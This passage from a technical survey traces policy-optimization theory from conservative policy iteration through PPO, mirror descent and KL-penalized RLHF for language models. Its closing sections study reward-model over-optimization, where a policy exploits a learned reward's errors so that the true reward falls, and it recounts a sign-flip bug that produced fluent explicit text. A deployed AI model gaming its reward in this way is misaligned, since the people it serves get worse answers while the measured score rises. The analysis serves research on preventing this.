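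A more recent proof, in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the clipped objective and covers repeated use of the same batch and a value function that learns alongside the policy. It shows that the average squared gradient of the true objective shrinks like T^(−2/5) after T updates, given suitable schedules for the learning rates, the batch size and the permitted KL divergence. A small gradient means that the policy is near a stationary point, which need not be a good policy, and performance may fall during training.

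The proof also assumes that the average KL divergence from the rollout policy stays below a budget κ at every gradient step, which clipping was supposed to ensure. It further assumes that every relevant action keeps a minimum probability and that the value function can represent the true values. Su and colleagues state that the guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO.

In their bound, the error from clipping is proportional to κ(1 + 1/ε)². For a fixed κ, narrowing ε from 0.2 to 0.1 more than triples this term, because clipping then discards more of the gradient. The actual error need not grow as much, but the result contradicts the intuition that a narrower interval is always safer. In this analysis, the KL budget keeps the new policy close to the old one, and clipping only adds error.

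### Are trust regions necessary?

Some researchers have argued that controlling the ratios directly could replace a limit on divergence. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) treats ratios between 0.5 and 2.0 as sufficient to enforce a trust region in total variation. If every action's ratio stays in that range, the total variation distance is at most one third. At γ = 0.99, this limit is about 66 times the largest distance for which the 2015 bound can be positive.

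Sun, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies*, proposed limiting the product of advantage and ratio change. Let m be the largest absolute value of (r − 1)A over all states and actions. With exact advantages, their theorem is

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ surrogate gain − 2γm/(1 − γ)

The formula contains no divergence term. But the surrogate gain is at most m/(1 − γ), so the right-hand side can be positive only if γ is below ½. The 2002 bound has the same restriction for a full switch. At γ = 0.99, the theorem cannot guarantee improvement for any update, however small, although Sun and colleagues present it as a monotonic improvement guarantee.

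TREFree stops rewarding a sample once (r − 1)A reaches 0.01. Like PPO, it removes the incentive to increase this quantity further but does not enforce the limit in the theorem. It still beat PPO and TRPO on every robot task tested except Hopper, and its ratios stayed in a narrower range than PPO's, which grew without bound. These experiments support the stopping rule as a practical method.

### The premises of 2002 in PPO as run

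Conservative policy iteration rested on six premises. Standard PPO treats them as follows:

| Premise in 2002 | PPO in practice |
|---|---|
| Exact mixture of old and new policy | A single network, changed by gradient steps |
| Penalty for the worst case over all states | Clipping for sampled actions in visited states |
| Restart distribution | Usually the task's own starting states |
| Measured advantage sets the step size | A fixed ε, usually with advantages rescaled in each batch |
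| True returns from the environment | Rescaled and cut-off rewards, plus a learned value function |
| Stop when the advantage is too small to measure | A preset amount of training, sometimes with a falling learning rate |

Only the restart distribution is compatible with the improvement bound, which allows any starting states. Rescaling the advantages reverses the logic of the fourth premise, because when the true advantages are close to zero and the estimates are mostly noise, it makes that noise as large as a strong signal.

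### Why PPO spread

PPO was easy to adopt. Schulman and colleagues wrote that it required changing only a few lines of an ordinary policy gradient program. OpenAI made it its default reinforcement learning algorithm and published an implementation in its Baselines repository. That code included the undocumented details as well as the clipped objective, so its users got most of the advantage over TRPO that Engstrom and colleagues measured. In the timings by Wang and colleagues, PPO variants needed 24 minutes for a million time steps on the robot tasks, while two newer methods, SAC and TD3, needed about three hours and about four hours respectively.

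Well-known projects also used PPO, including systems that played the video game Dota 2, manipulated a Rubik's cube with a robot hand and designed chip layouts. By 2020, according to Hsu and colleagues, clipping was so standard that papers often did not mention it.

Clipping also takes little computation for language models. Computing an importance ratio requires only the probability of the token the model wrote, whereas computing an exact KL divergence requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. In *TROLL*, Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025) describe PPO-style clipping as the standard choice for fine-tuning language models with rewards, but call it "a crude approximation" of a trust region.

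## 2017 to 2021: policy optimization as mirror descent

The theorems behind conservative policy iteration and TRPO can guarantee that a single update does not make the policy worse, but a policy can improve at every update and still settle far from the best one. Starting in 2017, theorists treated the whole series of updates as mirror descent and asked how quickly it approaches an optimal policy. When the action values are accurate, the resulting theorems allow much larger steps than the earlier bounds.

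### TRPO as a convex problem

The expected return is not a concave function of the policy, so the standard theory of mirror descent does not apply directly. *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) avoids this problem by optimizing over μ(s, a), the share of time that the program spends in state s taking action a, instead of the policy. The average reward, Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), is linear in μ, and so is the condition that the program enters each state as often as it leaves it.

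Mirror descent on μ with the ordinary KL divergence is REPS with a penalty on the divergence instead of a limit. Neu and colleagues proved that the part of this divergence that compares action probabilities is a valid mirror descent distance on its own. This is not obvious, because that part weights each state by how often the new policy visits it.

A full mirror step with this distance requires solving a new control problem at every update. TRPO takes a shortcut by using the old policy's advantages and ignoring the change in the state distribution. With exact advantages and a separate set of probabilities for each state, the result is

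π_{k+1}(a|s) = π_k(a|s) exp(η A_k(s, a)) / Z_k(s)

This is the exponential reweighting formula, applied in every state. It is also the update used by MDP-E, an algorithm that Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour published in 2009 for problems in which rewards change over time. Earlier proofs for MDP-E imply that its policies approach the optimum when rewards are fixed. Neu and colleagues concluded that the policies of exact TRPO do too.

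Their "exact TRPO" differs from the 2015 algorithm in more ways than they mention. A footnote states that the version Schulman and colleagues implemented "only differs in the learning rate". But that version limits KL(π_old‖π_new), whereas the formula above comes from a penalty on KL(π_new‖π_old). In the background section's three-action example with η = 1, a penalty in TRPO's direction would raise the best action's probability to 0.548 instead of 0.538, a small difference. A much larger departure is that a neural network cannot set the probabilities in each state separately.

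Neu and colleagues were less confident about A3C, a popular method that rewards randomness in the policy. They believed that it does not converge in general because its objective changes between updates and is not concave.

### Fixed and moving penalties

In *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) analyzed a broad class of penalties. They subtract a strongly convex function Ω of the action probabilities from the reward in every state. Most of the classical theory still holds: each policy has a value function, there is a unique optimal policy, and the usual iterative methods find it.

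However, a fixed Ω changes the optimum, as a reference penalty does. If Ω lies between L and U, the policy that is optimal with the penalty can lose up to (U − L)/(1 − γ) in true return. For example, if Ω is 0.1 times the KL divergence from a uniform policy over four actions and γ = 0.99, the loss can be as high as 13.9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Geist and colleagues also analyzed a penalty centered on the latest policy. This penalty limits how far each update moves the policy, while the original optimum remains the target.

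Neu and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty on a grid that had rewards of 5, 50 and 200, and the largest was the farthest away. A program had to learn its way around the grid from 500 samples in each of 500 rounds. With a moving penalty and a moderate step size, it sometimes found the path to the largest reward. Value iteration with a fixed penalty toward the uniform policy never found it at any step size. With very large steps, all the methods ended up at the reward of 50, because they committed to a route before they had learned the grid's layout. Large steps are therefore risky when the values come from an inaccurate model.

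### Why an exact step cannot make the policy worse

*Optimistic Policy Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (2020) describes policy mirror descent as policy iteration with a "soft" improvement step. In each state, the new policy is the distribution p that maximizes

Σ p(a) A_k(s, a) − (1/η) KL(p‖π_k)

This is the single-state problem from the background section with advantages in place of rewards, so it has the same exponential solution. Taking logarithms of that solution gives

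η A_k(s, a) = ln( π_{k+1}(a|s) / π_k(a|s) ) + ln Z_k(s)

Averaged over the old policy's actions, the left-hand side is zero, so ln Z_k(s) equals KL(π_k‖π_{k+1}). Averaging over the new policy's actions instead gives its expected advantage in state s:

g_k(s) = (1/η) ( KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k) + KL(π_k‖π_{k+1}) )

Neither divergence can be negative, so the new policy has a positive expected advantage in every state where it changes. In the three-action example with η = 1, the divergences are 0.122 and 0.116 nats, which sum to the rise in expected reward, 0.238. Geist and colleagues proved a corresponding inequality for other strongly convex choices of Ω.

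The performance difference lemma extends this result to many states. The change in performance is the average of g_k(s) over the states the new policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. Since g_k(s) is never negative, performance cannot fall, whichever states the new policy visits and whatever the step size. The 2002 and 2015 bounds include a penalty because they assume an advantage only on average over the old policy's states, so the new policy could still do worse in some states.

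In Kakade's two-state example, suppose the old policy almost always takes action 1 in both states. Action 2 then has an advantage of about 0.5 in state i and about −0.5 in state j. An exact mirror step makes action 2 more likely in i and less likely in j, and repeated steps raise the return from about 50 to the optimum of 50.5. The program needs accurate advantages in j, which the old policy rarely visits, to avoid the kind of update that halved the return in the TRPO section.

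### From improvement to an optimal policy

The same logarithmic formula also leads to a convergence rate. Averaging it over the actions of an optimal policy π* gives

Σ π*(a|s) A_k(s, a) = (1/η) ( KL(π*‖π_k) − KL(π*‖π_{k+1}) + ln Z_k(s) )

Averaging this over the optimal policy's states and dividing by 1 − γ turns the left-hand side into J(π*) − J(π_k), the remaining gap. A large gap therefore means the update either moves the policy closer to π* or has a large ln Z_k.

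Neither can continue indefinitely. If the first policy is uniform over n actions, its KL divergence from π* is at most ln n in each state, so the total progress toward π* is limited. The term ln Z_k(s)/η is part of the gain g_k(s), and the value of s rises by at least that gain. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value can rise by more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. Adding up the first k updates, and using the fact that the gap never grows, gives

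J(π*) − J(π_k) ≤ (1/k) × ( ln n / (η(1 − γ)) + 1/(1 − γ)² )

Agarwal, Kakade, Lee and Mahajan proved this rate for the natural policy gradient, using policies with one parameter for each action in each state. For these policies, a natural gradient step with exact values is the same as the mirror step. The rate is called dimension-free because it does not depend on the number of states. It depends only weakly on the number of actions. At γ = 0.99 and η = 1, about 10,100 updates guarantee a gap below 1 with four actions, and about 11,200 with 100,000 actions.

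Geist and colleagues had already obtained a rate of 1/k, but for the average gap over all updates and with a much larger constant. For four actions and the same settings, their bound is about 2 million divided by k. Their analysis covers more algorithms, including ones that evaluate each policy only partially.

The bound improves as η grows. Chelu, Zahavy and colleagues note in *Acceleration in Policy Optimization* (2023) that an infinite step size turns the update into ordinary policy iteration. Each update of exact policy iteration multiplies the largest gap by at most γ, so about 460 updates are enough to reduce it from 100 to 1. Guanghui Lan and Lin Xiao proved similarly fast, linear rates for policy mirror descent, Lan using regularization and Xiao using step sizes that grow geometrically.

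With exact values, then, the KL penalty only slows learning down.

### What convergence demands

At γ = 0.99, the 2015 bound allows a step of at most about 0.000013 nats per state, but an exact mirror step can move the policy by several nats and still improve it. The convergence theorem also rules out getting stuck at a poor policy, which the earlier improvement guarantees do not.

But it has stronger premises, because the action values must be exact or well estimated. If every estimate can be off by ε, the limit that Geist and colleagues derived for the average gap is 2γε/(1 − γ)², or 19,800ε at γ = 0.99. Performance can also fall during an update when the values are wrong, so Geist and colleagues suggested keeping the best policy found so far instead of the last one, although identifying it takes additional evaluation.

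The set of available policies must contain the result of each improvement step. In the two-state example, a network that always gives both states the same action probabilities cannot make action 2 more likely in state i and less likely in state j.

Finally, the first policy must give every optimal action some probability, because exponential reweighting can't raise a probability of zero. The exact theorem needs no mismatch coefficient because it assumes correct values everywhere, but the coefficient from 2002 is needed again when the program has to learn from data.

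Sherman and colleagues write that the assumptions of rich policy classes and good coverage are "generally deemed too strong to hold in practice". In their comparison of published results, the convergence rate proved by Agarwal and colleagues slows from 1/k to 1/√k for policies whose log probabilities are linear in given features, up to normalization. Approximation also leaves an error that further training does not remove and that grows with the mismatch coefficient.

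A bound for policy mirror descent shrinks like k^(−2/3) under the weaker condition that Sherman and colleagues prefer, but it also includes a term proportional to the fourth root of the value error, with a factor that grows slowly with k. Chelu and colleagues point out that the guarantees do not extend to deep networks, where a few gradient steps only approximate each update.

### Errors that average out

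Estimation error is also the best theoretical reason for keeping the KL penalty. Applying the exponential formula k times gives

π_k(a|s) = π_0(a|s) exp( η × sum of Q_j(s, a) over all earlier updates j ) / Z

Each Q_j is the estimate of the action values at update j. The policy therefore depends on the average of all past estimates, while a greedy policy uses only the latest one. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) bases a new performance bound on this averaging.

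For example, suppose a single state has two actions worth 1 and 0, and every estimate of either value has an independent random error with standard deviation 2. A greedy policy picks the worse action about 36% of the time, however long training lasts. After 100 KL-penalized updates from a uniform start, the chance that the policy favors the worse action is about 1 in 5,000.

The bound of Vieillard and colleagues depends on the size of the average error, so positive and negative errors can cancel. It also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) instead of its square, which at γ = 0.99 means a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. The 2019 bound of Geist and colleagues added up the sizes of the errors, so they could not cancel. Geist and colleagues noted that a 2012 analysis of a related algorithm, dynamic policy programming, did allow cancellation, but they left open whether this would carry over to their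 own framework.

Averaging does not remove systematic errors. If every estimate in the example overrated the worse action by 1.5, the policy would converge to that action. Neural networks make such errors likely, because each estimate usually starts from the previous network and the data sets overlap. *StaQ* (2025) describes tests of whether the errors still cancel. On simple problems with neural network values but exact policy updates, the averaged error fell below the latest error as training went on. This is encouraging, but the tests leave out the errors that arise when a network also has to represent the policy.

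Another practical drawback of an exact update with neural network values is that it requires the sum of all past estimates, so the program would have to store 10,000 networks after 10,000 updates. Conservative policy iteration similarly had to store all its past policies.

### Mirror descent policy optimization

Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, avoided the storage problem by training a single policy network. Their algorithm, MDPO, collects data with the current policy π_k and takes several gradient steps on the average of

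Σ π(a|s) A_k(s, a) − (1/t_k) KL(π‖π_k)

over the states in the data. One gradient step would not be enough, because the gradient of the KL term is zero at the old policy. The first step is therefore an ordinary policy gradient step, and the penalty takes effect only from the second. In the experiments, ten steps per batch worked best across the tasks and clearly better than one.

MDPO needs no Fisher matrix, line search or clipping. The step size t_k falls steadily from 1 to 0, on a schedule motivated by convex mirror descent theory. Xiao's fast rate requires growing step sizes, but it assumes exact values. Smaller steps make more sense when the estimates are noisy.

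Tomar and colleagues compared MDPO with TRPO and PPO on six simulated robot tasks, with ten million time steps per run. All three methods used the implementation details known to help PPO. The table gives average final scores over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | MDPO | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,361 ± 518 | 1,979 ± 672 | 2,051 ± 241 |
| Walker2d | 4,834 ± 607 | 4,473 ± 558 | 1,490 ± 292 |
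| HalfCheetah | 4,172 ± 1,156 | 3,751 ± 910 | 2,041 ± 1,319 |
| Ant | 5,211 ± 43 | 4,682 ± 278 | 59 ± 133 |
| Humanoid | 3,234 ± 566 | 4,414 ± 132 | 529 ± 47 |
| Humanoid Standup | 155,261 ± 3,898 | 149,847 ± 2,632 | 97,223 ± 4,479 |

Tomar and colleagues wrote that MDPO was better than or on par with TRPO on all tasks. The Humanoid result contradicts this, since TRPO scored 36% higher there and the intervals are far apart. MDPO has a similarly clear lead only on Ant, and the intervals overlap on the other four tasks. The results still support their narrower conclusion that good performance does not require TRPO's hard limit.

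The comparison with PPO is less reliable. Tomar and colleagues used the settings from the 2017 PPO paper, whose robot experiments lasted only one million steps. On Ant, PPO kept up with TRPO for the first million steps, reaching about 1,000, and then collapsed. Engstrom and colleagues had measured 3,292 for PPO on Walker2d, more than twice the score in the table. PPO's low scores may therefore be due more to instability in long runs with those settings than to a limit on what it can achieve.

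A second version of MDPO learns from stored data, including data from older policies. If its penalty is centered on the uniform policy instead of the latest one, the result is soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for robot control. SAC's penalty therefore keeps the policy close to a fixed reference, while MDPO's limits the size of each update. SAC had the higher average on four of the six tasks and MDPO on two, but the confidence intervals overlapped on all six.

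## 2016 to 2022: two KL terms enter language model training

Between 2016 and 2022, four projects brought together the step limit from PPO and the reference penalty from KL control in language model training. Their models and settings are now outdated, but later work started from the objective they developed.

### A melody model with a fixed reference

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) started with a small recurrent neural network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and it often repeated the same note. The researchers defined rewards for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key. They knew that these rules only partly describe good music, so they wanted to correct certain faults without losing what the network had learned from real songs.

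They kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network, π_ref, and trained another copy to maximize

average of r(y)/c − KL(π‖π_ref)

where y is a melody and r(y) is its total reward. This is the objective of KL control, with the pretrained network in place of the passive dynamics. It suits sequences better than it suits robots. KL control assumes that the controller can choose any probabilities for the next state, which a motor rarely allows. In a melody or a text, choosing the next element's probabilities is the same as choosing the next state's.

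Multiplying the objective by c shows that c is the weight of the KL penalty. For music, Jaques and colleagues used c = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, and trained with three variants of Q-learning. The share of notes in excessive repetitions fell from 63% to almost zero. Listeners rated the melodies from all three variants significantly higher than those from the pretrained network.

The listening test did not include a network trained on the rules alone, so it can't show that the reference improved the music. A separate measurement shows that the reference preserved some of the pretrained network's behavior. After training on the rules alone, the network chose notes with a typical probability of 0.026 under the pretrained network, about the same as notes picked at random from the 38 options. All three variants with a reference stayed above that level.

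Jaques and colleagues knew that a KL term could also limit the size of each policy update. They pointed out that an earlier algorithm, Ψ-learning, penalizes distance from the previous iteration's policy, and they compared its updates with those of REPS and TRPO. Their own method penalized distance from a fixed reference policy instead.

### GPT-2 and human judgments

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined this penalty with PPO. They worked at OpenAI with a version of the language model GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters. Human labelers picked the best of four texts, and a second network learned to predict their choices. The score r(x, y) from this learned reward model, for response y to prompt x, replaced the handwritten rules. PPO then maximized

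R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The average of the log ratio over the model's own responses is KL(π‖π_ref). Ziegler and colleagues credited the idea of penalizing this KL to Jaques and colleagues and gave three reasons for it. The penalty rewards randomness, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. For style tasks, it was also part of the task itself, because labelers judged only the style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

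Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different distances from the starting model. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during training to reach a KL divergence of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. PPO's adaptive penalty from 2017 also adjusts its coefficient during training, but its target is the distance from the rollout policy.

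After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote continuations that labelers preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for description. On summarization, labelers preferred model-written summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but this result is less convincing because the model mostly copied whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers favored copied summaries because they are quick to check.

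The penalty keeps the model's language similar to the starting model's, whether or not the reward is sensible. Without it, a model trained for positive sentiment produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily". In another run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but training still held the model close to natural language. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text.

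### Summaries and instructions

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarizing Reddit posts, with larger models, closer supervision of the labelers and about 65,000 comparisons. They used the KL term both to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. They also used a separate network for the value function, because updates to the value function could otherwise damage the pretrained policy.

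For three policies with 1.3 billion parameters, trained against the same reward model, they list both the penalty weight and the distance reached:

| β | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving β raised the divergence fivefold. The final models used β = 0.05, and their divergence reached 18 nats for the model with 1.3 billion parameters and 14 nats for the one with 6.7 billion. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only from examples. Part of the gain came from longer summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues pushed the optimization much further, people preferred the summaries less often, even though the predicted preference rate kept rising.

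Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters and to a wide range of requests from OpenAI's customers. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. They used β = 0.02, a clipping parameter of 0.2 and no discounting. They went through each batch of 512 responses once, in eight groups, so PPO took eight gradient steps per batch, compared with 320 in the 2017 robot benchmarks.

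Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. That figure includes the effect of an earlier training stage, in which the model imitated human-written answers. Labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained only by imitation, and this comparison better measures what PPO and the reward model added.

Ouyang and colleagues justified the KL penalty as protection against over-optimizing the reward model. Human ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. PPO still made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Continuing to train on pretraining text largely fixed this, but raising β did not, even at 2. The penalty probably failed here because it covers only responses to the training prompts, so behavior on other prompts can change without affecting it. TRPO's average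 KL divergence similarly leaves out states that the old policy never visits.

The methods reached language model training through shared researchers as well as published papers. John Schulman was first author of the TRPO paper at Berkeley and the PPO paper at OpenAI, and later coauthored the InstructGPT paper. Alec Radford coauthored the PPO paper and the 2019 and 2020 papers on human feedback. Jeffrey Wu and Paul Christiano worked on all three of OpenAI's human feedback papers. Ziegler and colleagues used the PPO code in OpenAI's Baselines repository.

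### The full objective

InstructGPT's training objective is

average of [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + 27.8 × average of ln π(z)

The first average is over customer prompts x and the model's own responses y, and the second is over pieces of text z from the original training data. The earlier OpenAI projects used only the first part.

PPO works toward the first part indirectly. Let s_t be the prompt plus the response up to token y_t, and let π_old be the rollout policy. Each token receives the reward

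r_t = −β ln( π_old(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) )

and the last token also receives r(x, y). From these rewards and a learned value function, the program estimates an advantage A_t for every token. It then takes gradient steps on

average of min( w_t A_t, clip(w_t, 0.8, 1.2) A_t ), with w_t = π(y_t|s_t) / π_old(y_t|s_t)

The procedure therefore involves three policies. The importance ratio w_t compares the new policy with the rollout policy, and the reward r_t compares the rollout policy with the starting model. Clipping serves the same purpose as the KL limit in TRPO, although it is not a KL term.

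| | Step limit | Reference penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Measured from | The rollout policy, replaced with every batch | The starting model, which stays fixed |
| Question it answers | Are the data still a fair guide to the new policy? | How much reward justifies a given departure from the starting model? |
| Origin | Improvement guarantees of 2002 and 2015 | KL control |
| Effect on the best policy | None | Changes it |

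The two KL terms also differ in size. TRPO allowed 0.01 nats per state in one update. A divergence of 18 nats over a summary of at most 48 tokens averages at least 0.375 nats per token. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on total variation distance above 2 nats, so an improvement theorem could not use a limit of 18 nats. But the reference penalty has a different purpose, and the 18 nats built up over thousands of updates.

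In the three-action example from the background section, the second action has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.3. Suppose each update maximizes the expected reward minus β KL(p‖π_ref) minus (1/η) KL(p‖π_old), with the second penalty standing in for clipping. With β = 1 and η = 0.5, the second action's probability rises to 0.374, 0.428 and 0.464 in the first three updates and approaches 0.538. With η = 5, it reaches 0.497 and 0.531 in two updates and approaches the same limit. Lowering β to 0.5 raises the limit to 0.760 for either value of η, so the second penalty affects only how fast the probability approaches the limit.

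### What an improvement guarantee would cover

None of the four papers claims that its updates are guaranteed to improve the policy. Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. cite PPO but neither TRPO nor conservative policy iteration. By then PPO was a standard tool, and the argument for using it did not involve its connection to the theorems.

As in KL control, even a valid guarantee would concern the penalized objective rather than the reward alone. The penalty adds a further complication because it depends on the policy itself, whereas the theorems assume a fixed reward. PPO records the penalty when it samples a response, so the recorded reward contains π_old where the true objective for the new policy contains π_new. For whole responses, the difference is exact:

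change in penalized objective = change in average recorded reward − β KL(π_new‖π_old)

The rise in recorded reward must therefore exceed β times the KL divergence of the step, so a theorem that guarantees only a rise is not quite enough. The correction is small in practice. With β = 0.02 and a step of 0.5 nats per response, it is 0.01 points of reward, and it shrinks faster than the step.

### The penalized optimum and its Bayesian reading

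For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

This formula is exponential reweighting with the starting model in place of the old policy and 1/β in place of the step size. Ziegler and colleagues already used it in 2019. On a test task with a known reward, they estimated the best achievable reward at several KL divergences. PPO fell well short of these estimates after two million samples, but longer training closed most of the gap.

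Small values of β make this optimum extreme. In the reward models for summaries and instructions, a one-point lead corresponds to a predicted 73% chance, approximately, that people prefer the higher-scoring response. With β = 0.05, the optimum multiplies the odds of generating that response rather than the other by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. Solving the formula for r(y) and inserting the result into the objective gives

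average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The term β ln Z does not depend on π, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. In one of the paper's examples, r(y) is the log probability that the text y is inoffensive. With β = 1, the posterior is the starting model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

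On this view, the penalty helps define the target. Korbak and colleagues argued that reward alone is the wrong goal for a language model, even if the reward is perfect, because the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts. They added that maximizing reward without the penalty leads to degenerate text, while other methods that minimize a KL divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. They concluded that the penalized method succeeds because it minimizes the divergence, and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning.

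The mathematics is sound, but the reading explains less about practice than the conclusion suggests, because Bayes' rule does not determine β. Setting β = 0.05 amounts to counting the same evidence twenty times, and InstructGPT's β = 0.02 amounts to counting it fifty times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such choices. They also note in a footnote that one could argue only the single best output matters for tasks such as translation or summarization, although they see benefits in keeping the full distribution there too.

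The equivalence also describes the end point of training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model reaches a given KL divergence from the starting model. Two models at the same divergence need not resemble the same posterior, so the formula describes the goal of training better than it describes the models people trained.

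### One decision or one per token

Ouyang and colleagues call their task a "bandit environment", the usual name for a problem with a single decision. The language model receives a prompt, responds and gets a reward, and the episode ends. But they also apply a KL penalty at each token and train a value function, which makes sense only if a response consists of many decisions. Stiennon and colleagues explicitly treat each token as a time step, with the reward model giving its score only at the end.

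Without discounting, the two descriptions have the same objective, because the token log ratios sum to the response's log ratio. They also have the same optimum. With one decision per token, the task is a KL control problem with the starting model as its passive dynamics. Multiplying the optimal controller's token probabilities gives the formula for whole responses.

The algorithm, however, relies on the per-token description in several places:

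- The value function estimates the outcome of a partial response. With a single decision, it would only have to estimate the average score for each prompt.
- A discount factor needs time steps. At γ = 0.99, the score of a 1,000-token response would count for only 0.004% at its first token, so it matters that all three OpenAI projects used γ = 1.
- The KL reward assigns the penalty to the tokens where the model departs from the reference. A single-decision method would subtract the total once.
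- Clipping applies to each token's ratio. If all 48 tokens of a summary had a ratio of 1.2, the ratio for the whole summary would be about 6,300.

Stiennon and colleagues also set λ, which controls how much the advantage estimates rely on the value function, to 0.95. At the first token of a 48-token summary, the final score has a direct weight of only 0.95⁴⁷, or about 9%. The rest of the estimate comes from the value function, so its errors affect early tokens most.

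What the 2015 bound guarantees also depends on whether each decision is a whole response or a single token. With one decision per response, the states are the prompts, which an update cannot change. The bound's penalty is then zero, and the surrogate is exact if it uses the ratio for the whole response and accurate averages. With one decision per token and γ = 1, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing for any update that changes the policy. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO with token ratios and no discount, so a useful guarantee for their method would have to depend on the length of the response instead of on γ.

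## 2022 to 2026: what closeness guarantees when the reward is learned

Every improvement guarantee in the earlier sections concerns the reward the algorithm optimizes. For InstructGPT, that was the score from a learned reward model, so whether people got better answers also depended on how the reward model's errors changed during training.

### The error term

Let the error of a learned reward model be its score minus the true reward. For any two policies,

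change in true reward = change in learned reward − change in average error

An update therefore improves the true reward only if the gain in learned reward exceeds the growth in average error. An error that is the same for every response cancels out, but errors that vary between responses do harm because optimization favors the responses that the reward model overrates.

In the background section's three-action example, the probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the true rewards are (0, 1, 0). Suppose a learned reward model wrongly gives the third action a score of 2. An exact mirror step with η = 1 then produces the probabilities (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The average learned reward rises by 0.650, from 0.700 to 1.350, but the average error grows by 0.658, so the average true reward falls from 0.300 to 0.292.

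### What a small KL divergence guarantees

If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that

loss in true reward compared with the reference ≤ √( KL(π‖π_ref) / 2 )

where the KL divergence is over whole responses. This bound holds however bad the learned reward model is. A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 0.1, but it limits any gain to 0.1 as well.

Practical systems usually go well beyond a KL divergence of 2 nats, where the bound guarantees nothing. Even best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, shifts the distribution of responses by about ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

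| Method | KL from the reference (nats) | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Best of 20 | 2.05 | None |
| GPT-2 style tasks (2019) | 6 to 10 | None |
| Final summarization models (2020) | 14 to 18 | None |

Bretagnolle and Huber's sharper inequality replaces the right-hand side with √(1 − e^(−KL)), which is always below 1. But this bound still allows a loss of 0.93 at 2 nats, and at 18 nats it differs from 1 by less than one part in 100 million, so at these distances any real protection must come from the accuracy of the reward model.

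### Measuring over-optimization

Over-optimization means raising the learned reward so far that the true reward falls. Measuring it precisely with human labelers would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

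As optimization continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), these formulas fit the results well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d (a − b d)

PPO: gold reward = d (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. According to the formulas, optimizing past the peak cancels the whole gain at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for PPO. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small divergences.

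Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced over-optimization, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

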